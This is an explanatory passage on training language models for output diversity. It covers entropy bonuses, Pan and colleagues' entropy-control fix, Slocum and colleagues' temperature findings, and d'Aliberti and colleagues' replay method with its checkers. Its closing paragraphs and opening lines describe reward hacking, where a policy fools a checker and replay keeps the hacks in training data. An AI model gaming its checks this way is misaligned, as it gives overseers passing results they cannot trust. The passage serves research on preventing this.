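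The formula for Soft Preference Learning suggests that an entropy bonus could make a dominant hack less common and a rare one more common. At α = 2β, the log-odds between any two responses are half what they are at the ordinary optimum. A 1,000-to-1 ratio between the frequencies of a hack and a good answer therefore shrinks to about 32 to 1, whichever of the two is more common.

### When variety is bad

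When Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,000 mathematics questions with an entropy term, entropy rose out of control and the reward fell sharply. On questions it answered incorrectly, the policy earned no reward but could still improve its objective by becoming less predictable, which led to more wrong answers. They solved this by applying the entropy term only where the answers were correct, which in their published code means only when every sampled answer to a question is correct. After the change, single-attempt accuracy was about the same as with a KL penalty, and pass@k was higher for large k, especially on difficult problems.

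That remedy needs a way to recognise correct answers, which open-ended writing lacks. Slocum and colleagues accept that quality falls if α is too high, but they argue that the most preferred responses remain the most likely and that most of the text stays intelligible even at very high settings. A developer can then choose how much quality to give up, but still has to measure the loss.

As Slocum and colleagues raised the temperature, the distance between response embeddings kept growing even as the text became incoherent. A language model that judged the variety of content eventually rated the incoherent text as less diverse. A developer who tuned α on embedding distance alone could therefore mistake incoherence for variety.

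Correct answers can differ in ways that don't matter. In ModeBench's Python task, a program that returns 2 as a divisor of 18 counts as a different solution from one that returns 9. When d'Aliberti and colleagues counted such pairs as one solution, the number of extra solutions that replay produced in eight attempts fell from 0.43 to 0.08 at the second difficulty level, and from 0.42 to zero at the third. Most of the gains on other tasks remained after similar changes.

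They also tested whether the variety had a practical benefit, which a count of solutions would not establish. After the model had answered, they removed an option, such as a colour in graph colouring or an ingredient in PantryPlan, and checked whether any of four correct answers still worked. Adding replay to Dr. GRPO raised the chance that at least one did by about 20 percentage points on graph colouring and 10 on PantryPlan, but by only 0.1 on MathIR.

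The value of the alternative solutions depends on the program that checks them. PantryPlan's checker does not test whether the food is safe or pleasant to eat, and d'Aliberti and colleagues caution that a solution may pass the check and still be risky or costly. If the policy could fool the checker, replay might preserve the hacks. Each new kind of hack would count as another solution, and the policy would train on it as often as on the sound ones. Because the method never deletes a stored example, the hack would stay in the training data even after the policy had stopped producing it.
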